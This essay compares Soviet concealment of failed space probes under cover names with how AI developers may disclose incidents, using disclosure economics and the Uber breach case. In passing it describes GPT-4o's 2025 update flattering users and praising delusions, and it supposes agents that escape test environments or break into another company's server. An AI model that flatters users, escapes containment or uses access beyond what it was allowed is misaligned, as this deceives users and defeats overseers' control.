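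When a rocket failed before reaching orbit, there was nothing to register and TASS needed no cover name, so officials continued to hide those failures completely. In February 1964, for example, a second test flight exploded when its third stage was supposed to ignite, and the debris fell 85 kilometres north of the Siberian town of Barabinsk.

On 27 March 1964 a Venus lander got stuck in Earth orbit, and officials named it Kosmos 27. They also found a cover name for a probe that did leave Earth orbit. Kosmos 27's fourth stage carried new equipment that recorded data during the failure and radioed it down on the next orbit. Engineers traced the problem to a wiring mistake that had probably ruined earlier flights as well, and a technician fixed it on the next rocket with 20 minutes of soldering. Officials hid failures from the public and foreigners, but this secrecy did not stop the engineers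 from learning what had gone wrong.

That next rocket sent its probe towards Venus on 2 April. Officials planned to announce the probe as Venera 2, but controllers discovered in the first radio session that it was leaking gas and would probably not survive the trip. TASS therefore called it Zond 1 and did not mention Venus. The probe fell silent on 24 May and passed Venus in July. Venera 1 and Mars 1 had both failed in public after TASS named their destinations. This time officials avoided that embarrassment by waiting a little longer before naming a destination.

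### The Zarya plan

The Kosmos label became less believable as officials put more satellites under it. By 1965 there had been about ninety. TASS had said in 1962 that the series was for science, but Soviet scientists published results from only some of the flights. In late 1964, Western writers had begun to suggest that some of the others were taking reconnaissance photographs. Several new kinds of military satellite were nearly ready, and they would not produce publishable science either.

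In October 1965 officials admitted in a secret memorandum, quoted in The Space Review, that the launches did not always fit the programme TASS had announced, "making it difficult to explain in print and at international meetings" that every Kosmos satellite was scientific.

A group that included Marshal Matvey Zakharov, chief of the General Staff, and Vladimir Semichastny, head of the KGB, proposed a second label, Zarya ("dawn"), to the Central Committee. They would present Zarya publicly as a programme for testing launch vehicles, control systems, communications, life support and landing methods, but use the name for future failed spacecraft and some military satellites. They would call one reconnaissance satellite Kosmos and the next one, of the same type, Zarya.

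Zarya would have suited stranded probes better than Kosmos did, because officials could have called any launch a test of a launch vehicle, much as they had with Tyazhely Sputnik. Kosmos satellites were described as studying the upper atmosphere, which a Venus lander stuck in Earth orbit does not do.

They dropped the plan soon afterwards. The Space Review has found no document explaining why, but offers some likely reasons based on circumstantial evidence. Foreigners might have taken two mysterious programmes for two military programmes. The second label would also have meant more paperwork. And Soviet analysts were working out the missions of secret American satellites from how they moved, so they knew that the Americans could do the same with Soviet ones.

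This last reason is the most persuasive. Two reconnaissance satellites in matching orbits would have looked alike whatever they were called, and giving them different names at random would itself have been evidence of deception.

### How outsiders identified the satellites

Two of the best-known analysts worked outside the intelligence agencies. Charles Sheldon studied the Soviet programme for the US Congress at the Library of Congress. Geoffrey Perry, a physics teacher at Kettering Grammar School in England, tracked satellites with his pupils.

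They started from the few facts that TASS gave about each Kosmos satellite and added tracking data. The angle of an orbit to the equator narrows down the rocket's launch site and direction. The time a satellite takes to orbit the Earth gives its average height. Its later behaviour gives a good indication of its purpose. A satellite that flies low and returns to the ground after a week or so is probably bringing back film, while a navigation satellite flies higher and stays up for years.

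Once analysts had sorted the satellites into families, they could see which ones did not belong. In 1966, Perry's group used this kind of analysis to work out from the orbits of some Kosmos satellites that the Soviet Union had an undisclosed launch site near Plesetsk, in northern Russia.

Failed planetary probes were among the easier cases, because the launch date was a strong clue. The Soviet Union usually launched probes in pairs and announced the one that worked. Here are three Venus landers that received Kosmos numbers, each next to the probe that left for Venus a few days earlier.

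| Cover name | Launch date | Probe that left for Venus | How long the last engine ran | Resulting orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos 167 | 17 June 1967 | Venera 4, 12 June | It did not fire | 187 to 286 km |
| Kosmos 359 | 22 August 1970 | Venera 7, 17 August | 25 seconds | 210 to 910 km |
| Kosmos 482 | 31 March 1972 | Venera 8, 27 March | 125 seconds of a planned 243 | 205 to 9,805 km |

Kosmos 167 was the best hidden of the three. Its engine failed to start because nobody had cooled the fuel pump beforehand, so it stayed in low orbit and came down after eight days. Its orbit could have passed for a reconnaissance satellite's, and only its launch date, five days after Venera 4's, made it suspicious.

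Kosmos 359 was more obvious because its engine had lit late and raised one side of the orbit before shutting down. The longer an engine ran before it failed, the easier it was to recognise the failure from the orbit. Kosmos 482's engine pushed the highest point of its orbit to nearly 10,000 kilometres from the Earth before stopping. Anyone who compared that orbit with Venera 8's launch date could guess what had happened.

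American intelligence agencies had even better information. By the early 1970s their infrared satellites could detect a large Soviet rocket within moments of ignition and watch it fail before it reached orbit. *Soviet Space Programs*, a top-secret American estimate from that period, judged that about three-quarters of Soviet launches supported military aims and that some of the civilian prestige programmes were in trouble.

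The Kosmos label therefore did little to deceive foreign specialists. But Soviet newspaper readers had neither tracking data nor access to Sheldon's reports, so they saw only another routine satellite. Deceiving them mattered because, as Anatoly Zak explains in *Spooky world of Kosmos satellites*, the leadership had staked so much prestige on the space programme that it could not admit failures publicly.

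### What secrecy cost other people

The most alarming episode was the explosion of the Mars rocket's fourth stage during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Astronautix's *Chronology* reports that the American radar operators who detected the debris at first feared the start of a Soviet nuclear attack. Drew Ex Machina supposes only that the debris caused some anxiety before the Americans identified it as a failed launch.

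Even on the milder account, this was a dangerous moment to surprise the people watching for missiles. An honest announcement after the failure would have come too late to help them. The Soviet Union would have had to tell the Americans about the launch beforehand, which it did not do even for missions that succeeded.

Ten years later, Kosmos 482 became the clearest case of harm from the secrecy itself. At about one in the morning on 3 April 1972, people on the South Island of New Zealand saw flaring objects in the sky. Over the next few days, residents found five titanium spheres, four measuring 38 centimetres across and one measuring 25. They had probably held the helium that pressurised the rocket's propellant tanks.

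Investigators examined the spheres in infrared light and found markings in Russian. RussianSpaceWeb's *Venera-72 stranded in Earth orbit for decades* links them to the fourth stage of Kosmos 482. The American satellite catalogue supports this, because it lists a piece of that stage as re-entering on 2 April, when it was already 3 April in New Zealand. But when New Zealand inquired, the Soviet authorities replied that the fragments had not come from the USSR.

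Soviet officials could have acknowledged the spheres as rocket parts without mentioning Venus, because TASS had already announced Kosmos 482 as a Soviet satellite. They may have denied ownership to avoid questions about the rocket or about responsibility for the debris. Their denial left New Zealanders to work out for themselves what had fallen and whether it was safe to handle.

Debris could also fall from flights that the Soviet Union had announced. On 5 September 1962, the day of Webb's letter, two policemen in Manitowoc, Wisconsin, found a nine-kilogram lump of metal in the street, too hot to touch. It was probably part of the spacecraft prototype whose braking engine had fired the wrong way in 1960, on an announced flight.

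The rest of Kosmos 482 remained a puzzle for half a century. In June 1972 American trackers noticed that a new object had separated from the probe. Some observers suspected that it was the lander, a 480-kilogram capsule built to survive entry into Venus's atmosphere, but they could not confirm it. The object's identity mattered because such a capsule might also reach the ground on Earth intact.

According to a Soviet file, the State Commission in charge of the mission ordered controllers on 28 April 1972 to separate the lander from the stranded probe and then stop working with it. The commission may have wanted a test, or a lighter spacecraft when the probe came down. Russian archivists declassified the decision in 2016, but the public could not read it until 2022.

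The lander came down on 10 May 2025, after 53 years in orbit. A Russian institute said it fell in the Indian Ocean west of Jakarta, while the US Space Force estimated that it had re-entered over the Pacific at least 40 minutes earlier.

### Why disclosure widened in the 1980s

The Soviet Union did not strand another planetary probe in Earth orbit after Kosmos 482, so its officials never had to decide in the 1980s whether to admit to one. This makes the end of the policy hard to date. By the time Mars 96, a Russian probe, failed to leave Earth orbit in November 1996, the Soviet Union no longer existed and the probe's destination was public knowledge.

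One obvious explanation is glasnost, the policy of greater openness that Mikhail Gorbachev introduced after he came to power in March 1985. It accounts well for disclosures that brought no practical benefit. In 1989, for example, the Soviet magazine Ogonyok described the 1960 launch-pad explosion that killed Marshal Nedelin, although no foreign scientist or customer needed to know about it.

But glasnost did not open up everything. Zak notes that the Soviet Union publicly denied having a military space programme, and that many military projects stayed unknown until the 1990s. Glasnost also came too late to explain the first change in planetary missions. In December 1984, three months before Gorbachev took office, the Soviet Union launched the two Vega probes to Venus and Halley's Comet with foreign instruments on board. It had already announced their destinations.

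The involvement of foreign partners better explains that change. Once scientists in France or West Germany had spent years building instruments for a particular planet, officials could no longer withhold the destination until the last engine had fired. If a Vega probe had got stuck in Earth orbit, calling it a Kosmos satellite would not have fooled those scientists.

The same was true of the two Phobos probes, which left for Mars and its moon Phobos in July 1988 with instruments from more than a dozen countries. Both failed, one on the way after controllers sent a faulty command and the other close to its target, and Soviet officials acknowledged both losses. Officials had also acknowledged the loss of Mars 1 in 1963, so these admissions are weaker evidence of a new attitude than they seem. The change was that officials had committed themselves to a destination before launch.

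The third explanation is commercial. In the 1980s the Soviet Union began offering its Proton rocket to foreign satellite owners. Those customers and their insurers would want to know how often it failed. Proton had also launched planetary probes, so an honest record would have to include Kosmos 419, a Mars probe that got stuck in Earth orbit in May 1971 when the rocket's last stage did not fire. Leaving it out would have been risky, because analysts like Sheldon and Perry had their own lists to compare it with.

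This gives a good reason to be open about one rocket, but it is inferred from what customers would have wanted, not from any known statement by officials. It also cannot explain the Vega announcements, because those were scientific missions with no customers. For planetary probes, the involvement of foreign partners fits the timing best, while glasnost probably made it easier to talk about the older failures.

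The Kosmos label survived on military satellites, which had neither foreign partners nor paying customers. Since 1991 Russia has announced civilian missions under their own names and kept Kosmos numbers for military ones, so a label once used to hide a satellite's purpose now identifies it as military. Some secrecy remains. In December 2013 a rocket that was supposed to carry three military satellites released a fourth. Observers became suspicious when radar showed an extra object and the Kosmos numbers later skipped ahead, and in May 2014 Russia listed all four satellites in a note to the United Nations.

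## Why failures were hidden, and what that predicts for AI developers

Pressure from abroad helps explain when Soviet officials changed what they announced, but not why they wanted to hide failures. Historians give three main reasons: the space race made failure embarrassing, the programme inherited its secrecy from the missile industry, and Soviet citizens could not punish leaders who hid things from them. Private companies share only some of these conditions, so what to expect from AI developers depends on which reason mattered most.

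### Prestige in a race

Soviet leaders used spaceflight to advertise socialism, so they had reason to hide failed launches. The space journalist Iaroslav Golovanov joked that the country first needed secrecy so that nobody would overtake it, and later so that nobody would know it had been overtaken. Siddiqi quotes the joke in his chapter of *Into the Cosmos* (Andrews and Siddiqi, 2011) and thinks it was not far from the truth. He adds that censors wanted the Party to appear in control of technology and nature, with no accidents.

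The 1965 flight of Voskhod 2 shows how this worked when officials could not hide a flight. Aleksei Leonov made the first spacewalk, but the spacecraft's automatic orientation system then failed before re-entry. The crew had to orient the spacecraft by hand, landed nearly 400 kilometres off course, and spent two nights in near-arctic cold while rescuers looked for them. Before the press conference, they rehearsed answers to sixty possible questions. Leonov's crewmate Pavel Beliaev then admitted the failure to reporters but hid the danger, saying that they had been "delighted" by it because it gave them a chance to use the manual controls.

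Prestige also explains how the Soviet Union publicized its Mars launches of autumn 1962 better than the other two reasons do. It publicized Mars 1 but kept silent about two failures of the same rocket, and a wish to protect missile secrets cannot account for that difference.

AI developers are also in a race, for customers, investors and researchers. If prestige was the main Soviet motive, we would expect a developer to be most secretive about failures that make it look worse than a rival. But a company can gain prestige from some failures. If its customers care about safety, publishing a fault its own testers found advertises its testing. An alarming failure may also be impressive, since an agent that escapes a well-built test environment must be capable. Kamanin used similar reasoning when he wanted to announce the stranded Venus probe in February 1961.

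### Secrecy inherited from missiles

Until the mid-1960s, Korolev's bureau mainly developed intercontinental missiles. In July 1955 the Soviet government tightened secrecy on all rocket work. It ordered each workplace to appoint a deputy director for secrecy and brought in KGB staff to help. The planetary programme began five years later under these rules, so secrecy was the default and its engineers needed permission to disclose anything.

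Some of this secrecy had little to do with defence. To register Gagarin's flight as a world record, officials had to tell the international aviation federation where it had launched. They did not want to name the missile range at Tiura-Tam, so two junior officers looked at a map and picked Baikonur, a town about 300 kilometres away. Western observers already knew the real location in the 1960s, but Soviet media used the false one for more than two decades. Siddiqi infers that the false location was mainly for Soviet citizens, who were supposed to think their space programme was purely civilian.

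The people who approved announcements also had good reason to be cautious. In 1967 Mozzhorin, who drafted the TASS texts, approved a newspaper article in which a general mentioned that military officers ran the launch facilities. The American press picked it up, the defence minister demanded an investigation, and Mozzhorin nearly lost his job. His group usually held back even harmless information for fear of such trouble. Space officials complained that the resulting articles were poor publicity, but Siddiqi mentions no one who was punished for withholding too much.

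Many AI companies have a milder version of the same problem, though most did not grow out of a weapons programme. A lawyer or press officer who approves a frank incident report may be blamed if it leads to a lawsuit, but is unlikely to be blamed for approving a vague one. If such caution is the main cause of secrecy, a developer should be about as reluctant to publish technical details of its successes as of its failures. If it shares details freely only when the news is good, concern for prestige is the better explanation.

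### A public that could not punish concealment

The economic historian Mark Harrison puts more weight on who could hold Soviet leaders to account. Harrison (2017) writes in *Secrecy and State Capacity* that they felt no obligation to explain their decisions or the results in public, but felt obliged to one another under a code of silence. They called this code "conspirativeness" and had brought it from the revolutionary underground. Nobody had a right to know anything, and senior officials let their juniors know particular things only while the juniors needed to know them.

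Harrison argues that hiding results protects rulers by keeping people from judging their competence. A failed launch is the kind of result he means. A reader who knew that eight of the first ten planetary probes had failed to leave Earth orbit might have asked who was in charge and how much the probes had cost.

Secrecy was also burdensome. In the Soviet Lithuanian KGB's archive, at least a third of the paperwork from 1954 to 1982 existed only to keep track of other secret paperwork. Harrison puts this at roughly ten times the comparable American burden in 2010, though he warns that one archive may not be typical. He reasons that leaders who accepted such a burden must have expected large benefits. But the burdens of secrecy did not necessarily fall on those who benefited from it. New Zealanders, for example, bore the burden when Soviet officials disowned the titanium spheres in 1972.

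Many people can punish a company. Customers can leave, investors can sell, employees can resign and talk to reporters, and anyone it has harmed can sue. Leaks are also easier now. Harrison notes that most Soviet secrets were on paper, which took a photocopier or a lot of typing to reproduce, whereas an employee today can copy a file in seconds.

However, these people can punish a company only for what they find out about. If customers leave whenever a company admits a failure, it has a reason to hide the next one. Hiding a failure is the worse choice only if getting caught is likely enough, and hurts the company enough more than confessing would, to outweigh the chance of getting away with it.

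### What the United States hid

The United States was in the same race and also used rockets derived from missiles. The Atlas that carried Mariner 1 in July 1962 was developed from an intercontinental missile, but NASA still let the public see that launch fail. Concern for prestige and the use of missile-based rockets were therefore not enough to make a government hide its failed planetary probes.

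The American military also used a cover name. From 1959 the first American spy satellites flew under the name Discoverer, which the Air Force presented as a programme of engineering and scientific tests. The public heard about many of its failures, including lost capsules, but not that the capsules were built to bring back film. American officials ran into the main drawback of this kind of cover before Soviet officials did. According to The Space Review, a scientific cover story led scientists to expect results, which became awkward for the military.

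In 1958 the US Navy secretly tried to put satellites weighing about a kilogram into orbit, in a project called NOTSNIK. The project failed and remained classified until the 1990s, according to Popular Science's *The Secrets of Yuri Gagarin, Fifty Years Later* (2011). Until then, the American public knew as little about those failures as Soviet readers did about the Mars rockets lost in October 1960.

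NASA failed in public while other American agencies failed in secret, even though they all answered to the same press and electorate. The obvious difference is the purpose of their work. Congress had set up NASA as a civilian agency, and reporters watched its launches from the Florida coast. In the Soviet Union, the same design bureau ran both the planetary probes and the missiles.

Accountability still mattered, because someone had to keep the civilian side open. *Secrecy and the Soviet State* (Harrison, 2023) points out that Western governments also had military secrets, but journalists, campaigners and politicians kept challenging the limits on disclosure. Kerr and Miller did this when they asked NASA for its list of Soviet failures. No Soviet legislator could have asked for a similar list at home.

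On this evidence, prestige best explains which failures Soviet officials hid, missile secrecy made hiding them easy, and the practice lasted for decades because no one at home could object. The American case also suggests that a single AI company may be candid about one part of its work and secretive about another. It might freely report problems with a public chatbot but say almost nothing about models it uses only internally or supplies to the military.

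### Why silence can give a company away

Economists have studied a simpler version of the same choice, in which a company knows something about itself that outsiders would like to know. They ask when the company will publish the information and when it will keep quiet.

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that a company that can prove its record will nearly always publish it, because outsiders will treat silence as bad news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) calls this the "unraveling" argument. Suppose every AI developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, all scores are equally likely, and each developer can prove its own. At first only those above 80 publish. Outsiders then assume that a silent developer scores 40, the average of the rest.

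A developer with a score of 70 now looks much worse than it is, so it publishes too, as does every other developer above 40. The average of the silent developers falls to 20, so those between 20 and 40 publish as well. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith takes Stanford students through the same steps using grades.

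By this argument, hardly anyone would hide anything, but it holds only if publishing does the company no harm. Smith's notes include a 1983 model by Robert Verrecchia in which publishing does a fixed amount of harm. With scores from 0 to 100, a company stays silent if its score is below twice that amount, so a harm of 10 points keeps companies scoring below 20 silent. For an AI developer, the harm might come from revealing a trade secret, or a weakness that attackers could use before it is fixed.

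The argument also works only if outsiders know the company has something to publish. Ronald Dye dropped this assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985), and his result fits failed launches much better.

### Dye's model, with numbers

In Dye's model, outsiders cannot tell a company that is hiding bad news from one that has no news. The company's quality is again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and p is the chance that the company has evidence about it. A company with evidence can publish it truthfully or keep quiet, but one without evidence can only keep quiet, and it cannot prove that it has nothing.

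A company with evidence publishes only if its score is higher than the value outsiders give to a silent company. Call that value T. Outsiders work it out by averaging the two kinds of silent company:

- companies with no evidence, which make up a share 1 − p of all companies and are worth 50 on average
- companies hiding a score below T, which make up a share p × T/100 and are worth T/2 on average

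Setting T equal to this average gives

T = [50(1 − p) + pT²/200] ÷ [(1 − p) + pT/100]

This rearranges into a quadratic equation, whose positive solution is

T = 100(√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) ÷ p

The same algebra gives the chance that a silent company is hiding something, which is 1 − √(1 − p).

| Chance that the company holds evidence (p) | It hides scores below | Chance that a silent company is hiding something |
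|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41.4 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 24.0 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9.1 | 90% |

If outsiders think there is a 50% chance that a company has evidence (p = 0.5), it can hide any result below 41.4. They mostly don't hold its silence against it, because 71% of silent companies have nothing to publish. As p rises, outsiders grow more suspicious of silence and fewer companies benefit from it. But even at p = 0.99, companies still benefit from hiding their worst results, so the most serious failures come out last.

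Outside detection raises p. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, a later paper by Dye, models investors who sometimes learn whether a company has received information. The more likely they are to learn this, the less the company withholds.

A newspaper reader in Moscow in October 1960 had no idea that anyone had launched a rocket to Mars, so p was close to zero and officials lost nothing by staying silent. But p was close to one for an American radar operator watching a heavy satellite circle the Earth during a launch window for Venus.

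The five stranded probes of 1962 fit the model less well. Soviet officials stayed silent about them even though foreign trackers knew they existed. One likely reason is that the model assumes a single audience, while the officials had several and may have cared most about the domestic one. They could also hope that the Americans would keep what they knew to themselves, which was a reasonable expectation until September 1962.

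### What the model leaves out

In Dye's model, a company can stay silent but cannot lie. Smith explains that an auditor or the threat of a lawsuit might keep disclosures truthful. Grossman and Milgrom allowed statements that were vague but true, and assumed the audience would believe the worst interpretation of them.

A cover name breaks these rules. The claim that Tyazhely Sputnik had completed its mission was false, and the Kosmos label put a stranded Venus lander in a series that was officially for science. Soviet readers did not assume the worst about a vague Kosmos announcement, because the announcements for dozens of ordinary satellites had been equally vague.

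In the model, a cover name is an attempt to lower p by presenting what outsiders can see as routine, which implies that nothing failed. It is worth using when outsiders can see that something has happened but can't tell what was intended. If they can see nothing, silence is easier and safer.

Lying is riskier for a company than it was for TASS, because courts and regulators can punish false statements. A careful company would therefore choose words that are true but misleading, like Sedov's denial that Tyazhely Sputnik carried a person.

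### Evidence from hacked companies

Hacked companies offer a fairly direct test of Dye's idea, because outsiders usually can't see a hack. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, studied 276 attacks on 156 companies listed on American stock markets between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases the company disclosed the attack before or at the same time as outsiders discovered it. In 47 cases the company had known about the attack for at least two days and said nothing until an outsider found out.

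The hidden attacks appear to have been worse. Share prices fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after a prompt disclosure and by 3.56% in the month after an outsider exposed a hidden attack. Part of the larger fall may be punishment for the concealment, but the hidden attacks were also more severe according to damage estimates and an index based on the type and number of stolen records.

Amir and colleagues then used Dye's model to estimate how suspicious investors must be before a company discloses an attack. They assumed that disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the largest loss a company will admit to, which makes that largest loss twice the average, or 1.44%. At that point, a company loses as much by admitting the attack as it would from investors' suspicion if it stayed silent. Dividing 1.44% by the 3.56% loss from a hidden attack gives about 0.4, so companies disclose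 once investors think there is about a 40% chance that they are hiding an attack.

I would not rely heavily on the exact 40% figure. The 47 hidden attacks are only the ones that outsiders discovered, and a theft that affects millions of customers is easier to discover than a small one. The model also assumes that outsiders never discover hidden attacks, although they discovered all 47. The general pattern, in which companies admit milder attacks and hide worse ones, is more reliable.

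The results on lawsuits are mixed. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the three researchers' summary of their work, suggests that companies keep quiet mainly because lawsuits almost always follow disclosure. But the researchers also found that companies in high-tech industries, which they assume face more lawsuits, were more likely to disclose. Both can be true, because the fear of being sued over an attack encourages companies to hide it, but they can also be sued for hiding it, which encourages disclosure.

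### Five predictions

The Soviet record and disclosure theory together suggest five predictions about AI developers. Each comes with the evidence that would count against it.

1. Developers will not announce serious failures that outsiders could not have detected. Soviet officials never announced a rocket that failed to reach orbit, and in Dye's model the worst results stay hidden. Developers would refute this by repeatedly publishing serious incidents that never left their own computers, before any leak, outside question or legal deadline. Minor incidents would not count, because companies in the model publish mild bad news anyway.

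2. When outsiders can detect a failure, developers will announce it in words that hide what went wrong. Tyazhely Sputnik and Kosmos 21 are the models here. The prediction fails if a developer's first public account usually explains what the system did, which limit it broke and which safeguard failed, and if outsiders later find nothing important to add.

3. A duty to register incidents will produce a name and few facts. The Soviet Union could satisfy the United Nations with a Kosmos number, a date and an orbit, and it satisfied the aviation federation with the wrong town. Reports that regularly explain causes and consequences in more detail than the law requires would refute this.

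4. Rivals and governments will know more than the public. In 1962 President Kennedy had a fact sheet on Soviet failures while newspaper readers had rumours. The prediction fails if developers tell the public about as much as they tell competitors and officials. A short delay while engineers fix a security hole would not be good evidence either way.

5. Disclosure will widen once someone who matters can punish concealment. Soviet officials named the destinations of the Vega probes in advance when foreign scientists had instruments on board. If a regulator, large customer or insurer gains the power to punish concealment and developers carry on as before, the prediction is wrong. It also loses support if they become much more open without any such pressure.

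Some of these predictions are more likely to be wrong than others. Rivals and governments know more than the public in any industry with confidential reporting, so finding the same thing among AI developers would be weak evidence for the Soviet comparison. The prediction about misleading words is the most likely to be wrong, because a company that has been found out could tell the truth instead.

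The prediction about undetectable failures is hard to test because outsiders rarely hear about the incidents that would best confirm it. Leaks, court documents and former employees may reveal a few, but a lack of announcements doesn't by itself show that a developer is hiding incidents, since there may have been none.

Punishing concealment may also work less well than lawmakers expect. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) assumes that companies weigh the costs and benefits of disclosure even when the law requires it. A large fine does little if companies are unlikely to be caught. However, *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) finds that stricter law can be an efficient way to get companies to share information. When hiding bad news becomes risky enough, silence starts to indicate that there is no bad news.

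### Uber's bug bounty

The most serious objection to this comparison is that companies, unlike the Soviet government, don't control the newspapers or the courts. This might deter them from using a cover name, or prevent them from keeping one going for long, but it didn't stop the ride-hailing company Uber from trying.

Hackers had stolen data about Uber's drivers in 2014, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, was investigating the company's security. Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, became Uber's chief security officer in 2015 and testified to the FTC under oath in November 2016. Ten days later he learned that hackers had broken in again through the same weakness, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*. They had taken records of about 57 million users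 and drivers. Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out".

Uber had a bug bounty programme, which paid outside researchers for reporting security flaws. Sullivan and his staff tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 through this programme. The hackers signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the break-in as "research" into vulnerabilities and falsely stated that they had not taken any data, according to the appeals court's opinion in the case, *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025). Courthouse News reported that a prosecutor told the appeals court the programme's rules excluded downloading data with an Amazon access key, as the hackers had done.

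This closely resembles the use of Kosmos numbers. Uber's staff filed a serious failure under an existing programme full of genuine, harmless entries, where one more payment would not stand out. But Uber did not announce the payment, so the label was more like a cover name kept ready in case somebody found the payment and asked about it.

The concealment lasted about a year. Uber hired a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, in autumn 2017, and Sullivan told him that the hackers had not downloaded any data. Khosrowshahi found out the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach that November. The hackers had kept quiet, and new management that had no part in the original decision ended the secret. Old Soviet failures also came to light during glasnost under leaders who had not hidden them, though it took decades.

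Uber later paid $148 million to settle with all fifty states and the District of Columbia, and the FTC replaced its settlement with a stricter one. Prosecutors did not charge the company, partly because its new leaders had investigated and disclosed the breach promptly, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Uber Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement Related to 2016 Data Breach*. A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC and of concealing a felony, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. The appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in June 2026, according to MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026).

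Nothing like this happened to the officials who named Kosmos 21, so the objection is partly right. A company can use a misleading label, but it may not be able to keep the secret for long, and someone may be punished for it. Prosecutors also rewarded the company for admitting what it had done, and that kind of incentive should lead companies to disclose more.

But the deterrent has large gaps. Sullivan's lawyers argued that the government had never before prosecuted an individual over a company's handling of a cyber incident, according to MLex's *Former Uber security officer asks US appeals court to revisit conviction* (2025). His conviction also depended on unusual facts. The obstruction charge required an official investigation already under way, and the other charge required him to have concealed a felony, which the hackers had committed.

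Suppose a developer's own agent breaks into another company's server. Staff who concealed the incident might not face either charge, because there may be no investigation to obstruct and it may be unclear whether any person has committed a felony.

### How much one case can support

The Soviet planetary programme is a single case in which many things changed together. Officials switched from silence to Kosmos numbers only once, under several pressures, so we cannot know what they would have done in 1963 without Stevenson's letter. The United States is a useful comparison, but it differed from the Soviet Union in far more than how it treated failed launches.

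Uber is also a selected example, chosen from the cases that came to light because it resembles the Soviet practice unusually well. It shows that a company can behave this way, but not how many do. The study of hacked companies is better evidence of how common this is, though it also misses every attack that stayed hidden.

AI developers may also behave as predicted for reasons unrelated to Soviet history. Dye's model already implies that companies hide their worst news when outsiders cannot tell whether there is any. The Soviet case adds the cover name, which the model rules out. The comparison therefore depends most on how developers describe failures that outsiders have already noticed, such as the July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face.

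## AI developers' disclosures before July 2026

Until California's reporting duty took effect in January 2026, almost nothing in American law required developers to tell anyone about an AI incident. Their earlier disclosures are therefore fairly good evidence of what they disclose by choice. When users could see that a chatbot was misbehaving, its developer usually explained the cause within days or weeks. OpenAI did not tell the public when a hacker got into its internal forum in 2023, a breach that outsiders had not seen. But developers have also published embarrassing test results that nobody outside could have discovered, whereas Soviet officials never volunteered such information about a lost rocket.

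### What the companies promised in 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the request of the US government. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple in July 2024. None of the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was a promise to report incidents.

The companies promised to work towards sharing information with each other and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They also promised prizes for outsiders who found weaknesses, but did not promise to disclose what those outsiders found. They agreed to publish a report with each major new model, covering its limitations and the results of safety tests, but a report published at release cannot cover failures that happen afterwards.

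If an AI agent had found a password in 2023 and used it to log in to another firm's server, its developer could have kept the incident secret without breaking any of the eight commitments.

That October, the G7 governments went slightly further in their Hiroshima Process (2023) code of conduct. They asked developers to work towards "reporting of incidents" and encouraged them to keep records of incidents that others report to them. However, the code is voluntary, and it does not define an incident, set a deadline or name an authority to receive reports.

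*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more practical plan. Developers would report incidents and near misses to governments, independent experts and other developers, but not to the general public. A developer would receive other developers' reports only if it contributed its own, so it could not learn from its rivals' failures while hiding its own. Several of the researchers had worked at Google DeepMind, so at least one large developer had people thinking about the problem.

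The 2023 commitments also included no way to check whether companies kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. Companies averaged 34% on encouraging outsiders to report weaknesses, and half of them scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

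All 16 companies reported what their models could do. OpenAI had the highest overall score, but Wang and colleagues gave it no credit for reporting its models' limitations. They relied only on companies' own public documents, so a low score may mean that a company did the work but published no evidence of it, which is still a failure to disclose.

### Three failures that users could see

In 2025 OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each had to explain a chatbot that had visibly gone wrong.

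| Failure | Who noticed first | Fault began | First formal statement | Detailed account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Some testers had doubts before launch; users then complained | 24 April | 29 April | 2 May |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Users and xAI staff, within hours | 7 July | 8 July | 11 July |
| Worse answers from Claude | Users | 5 August | Before 9 September | 17 September |

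In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained that the updated model praised almost anything they wrote, including delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat (2025). OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called this statement "relatively thin" and mentioned that several journalists were already looking into the story.

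Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a much fuller explanation. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery. It had no test for flattery before launch. Some expert testers had warned that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it.

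OpenAI published the testers' warning, which nobody outside the company could have known about, and so gave critics evidence that it had overruled its own staff. This counts against the prediction that developers will describe visible failures in words that hide what went wrong. But users had already found this failure, so the account does not show what OpenAI would do about one that users had missed.

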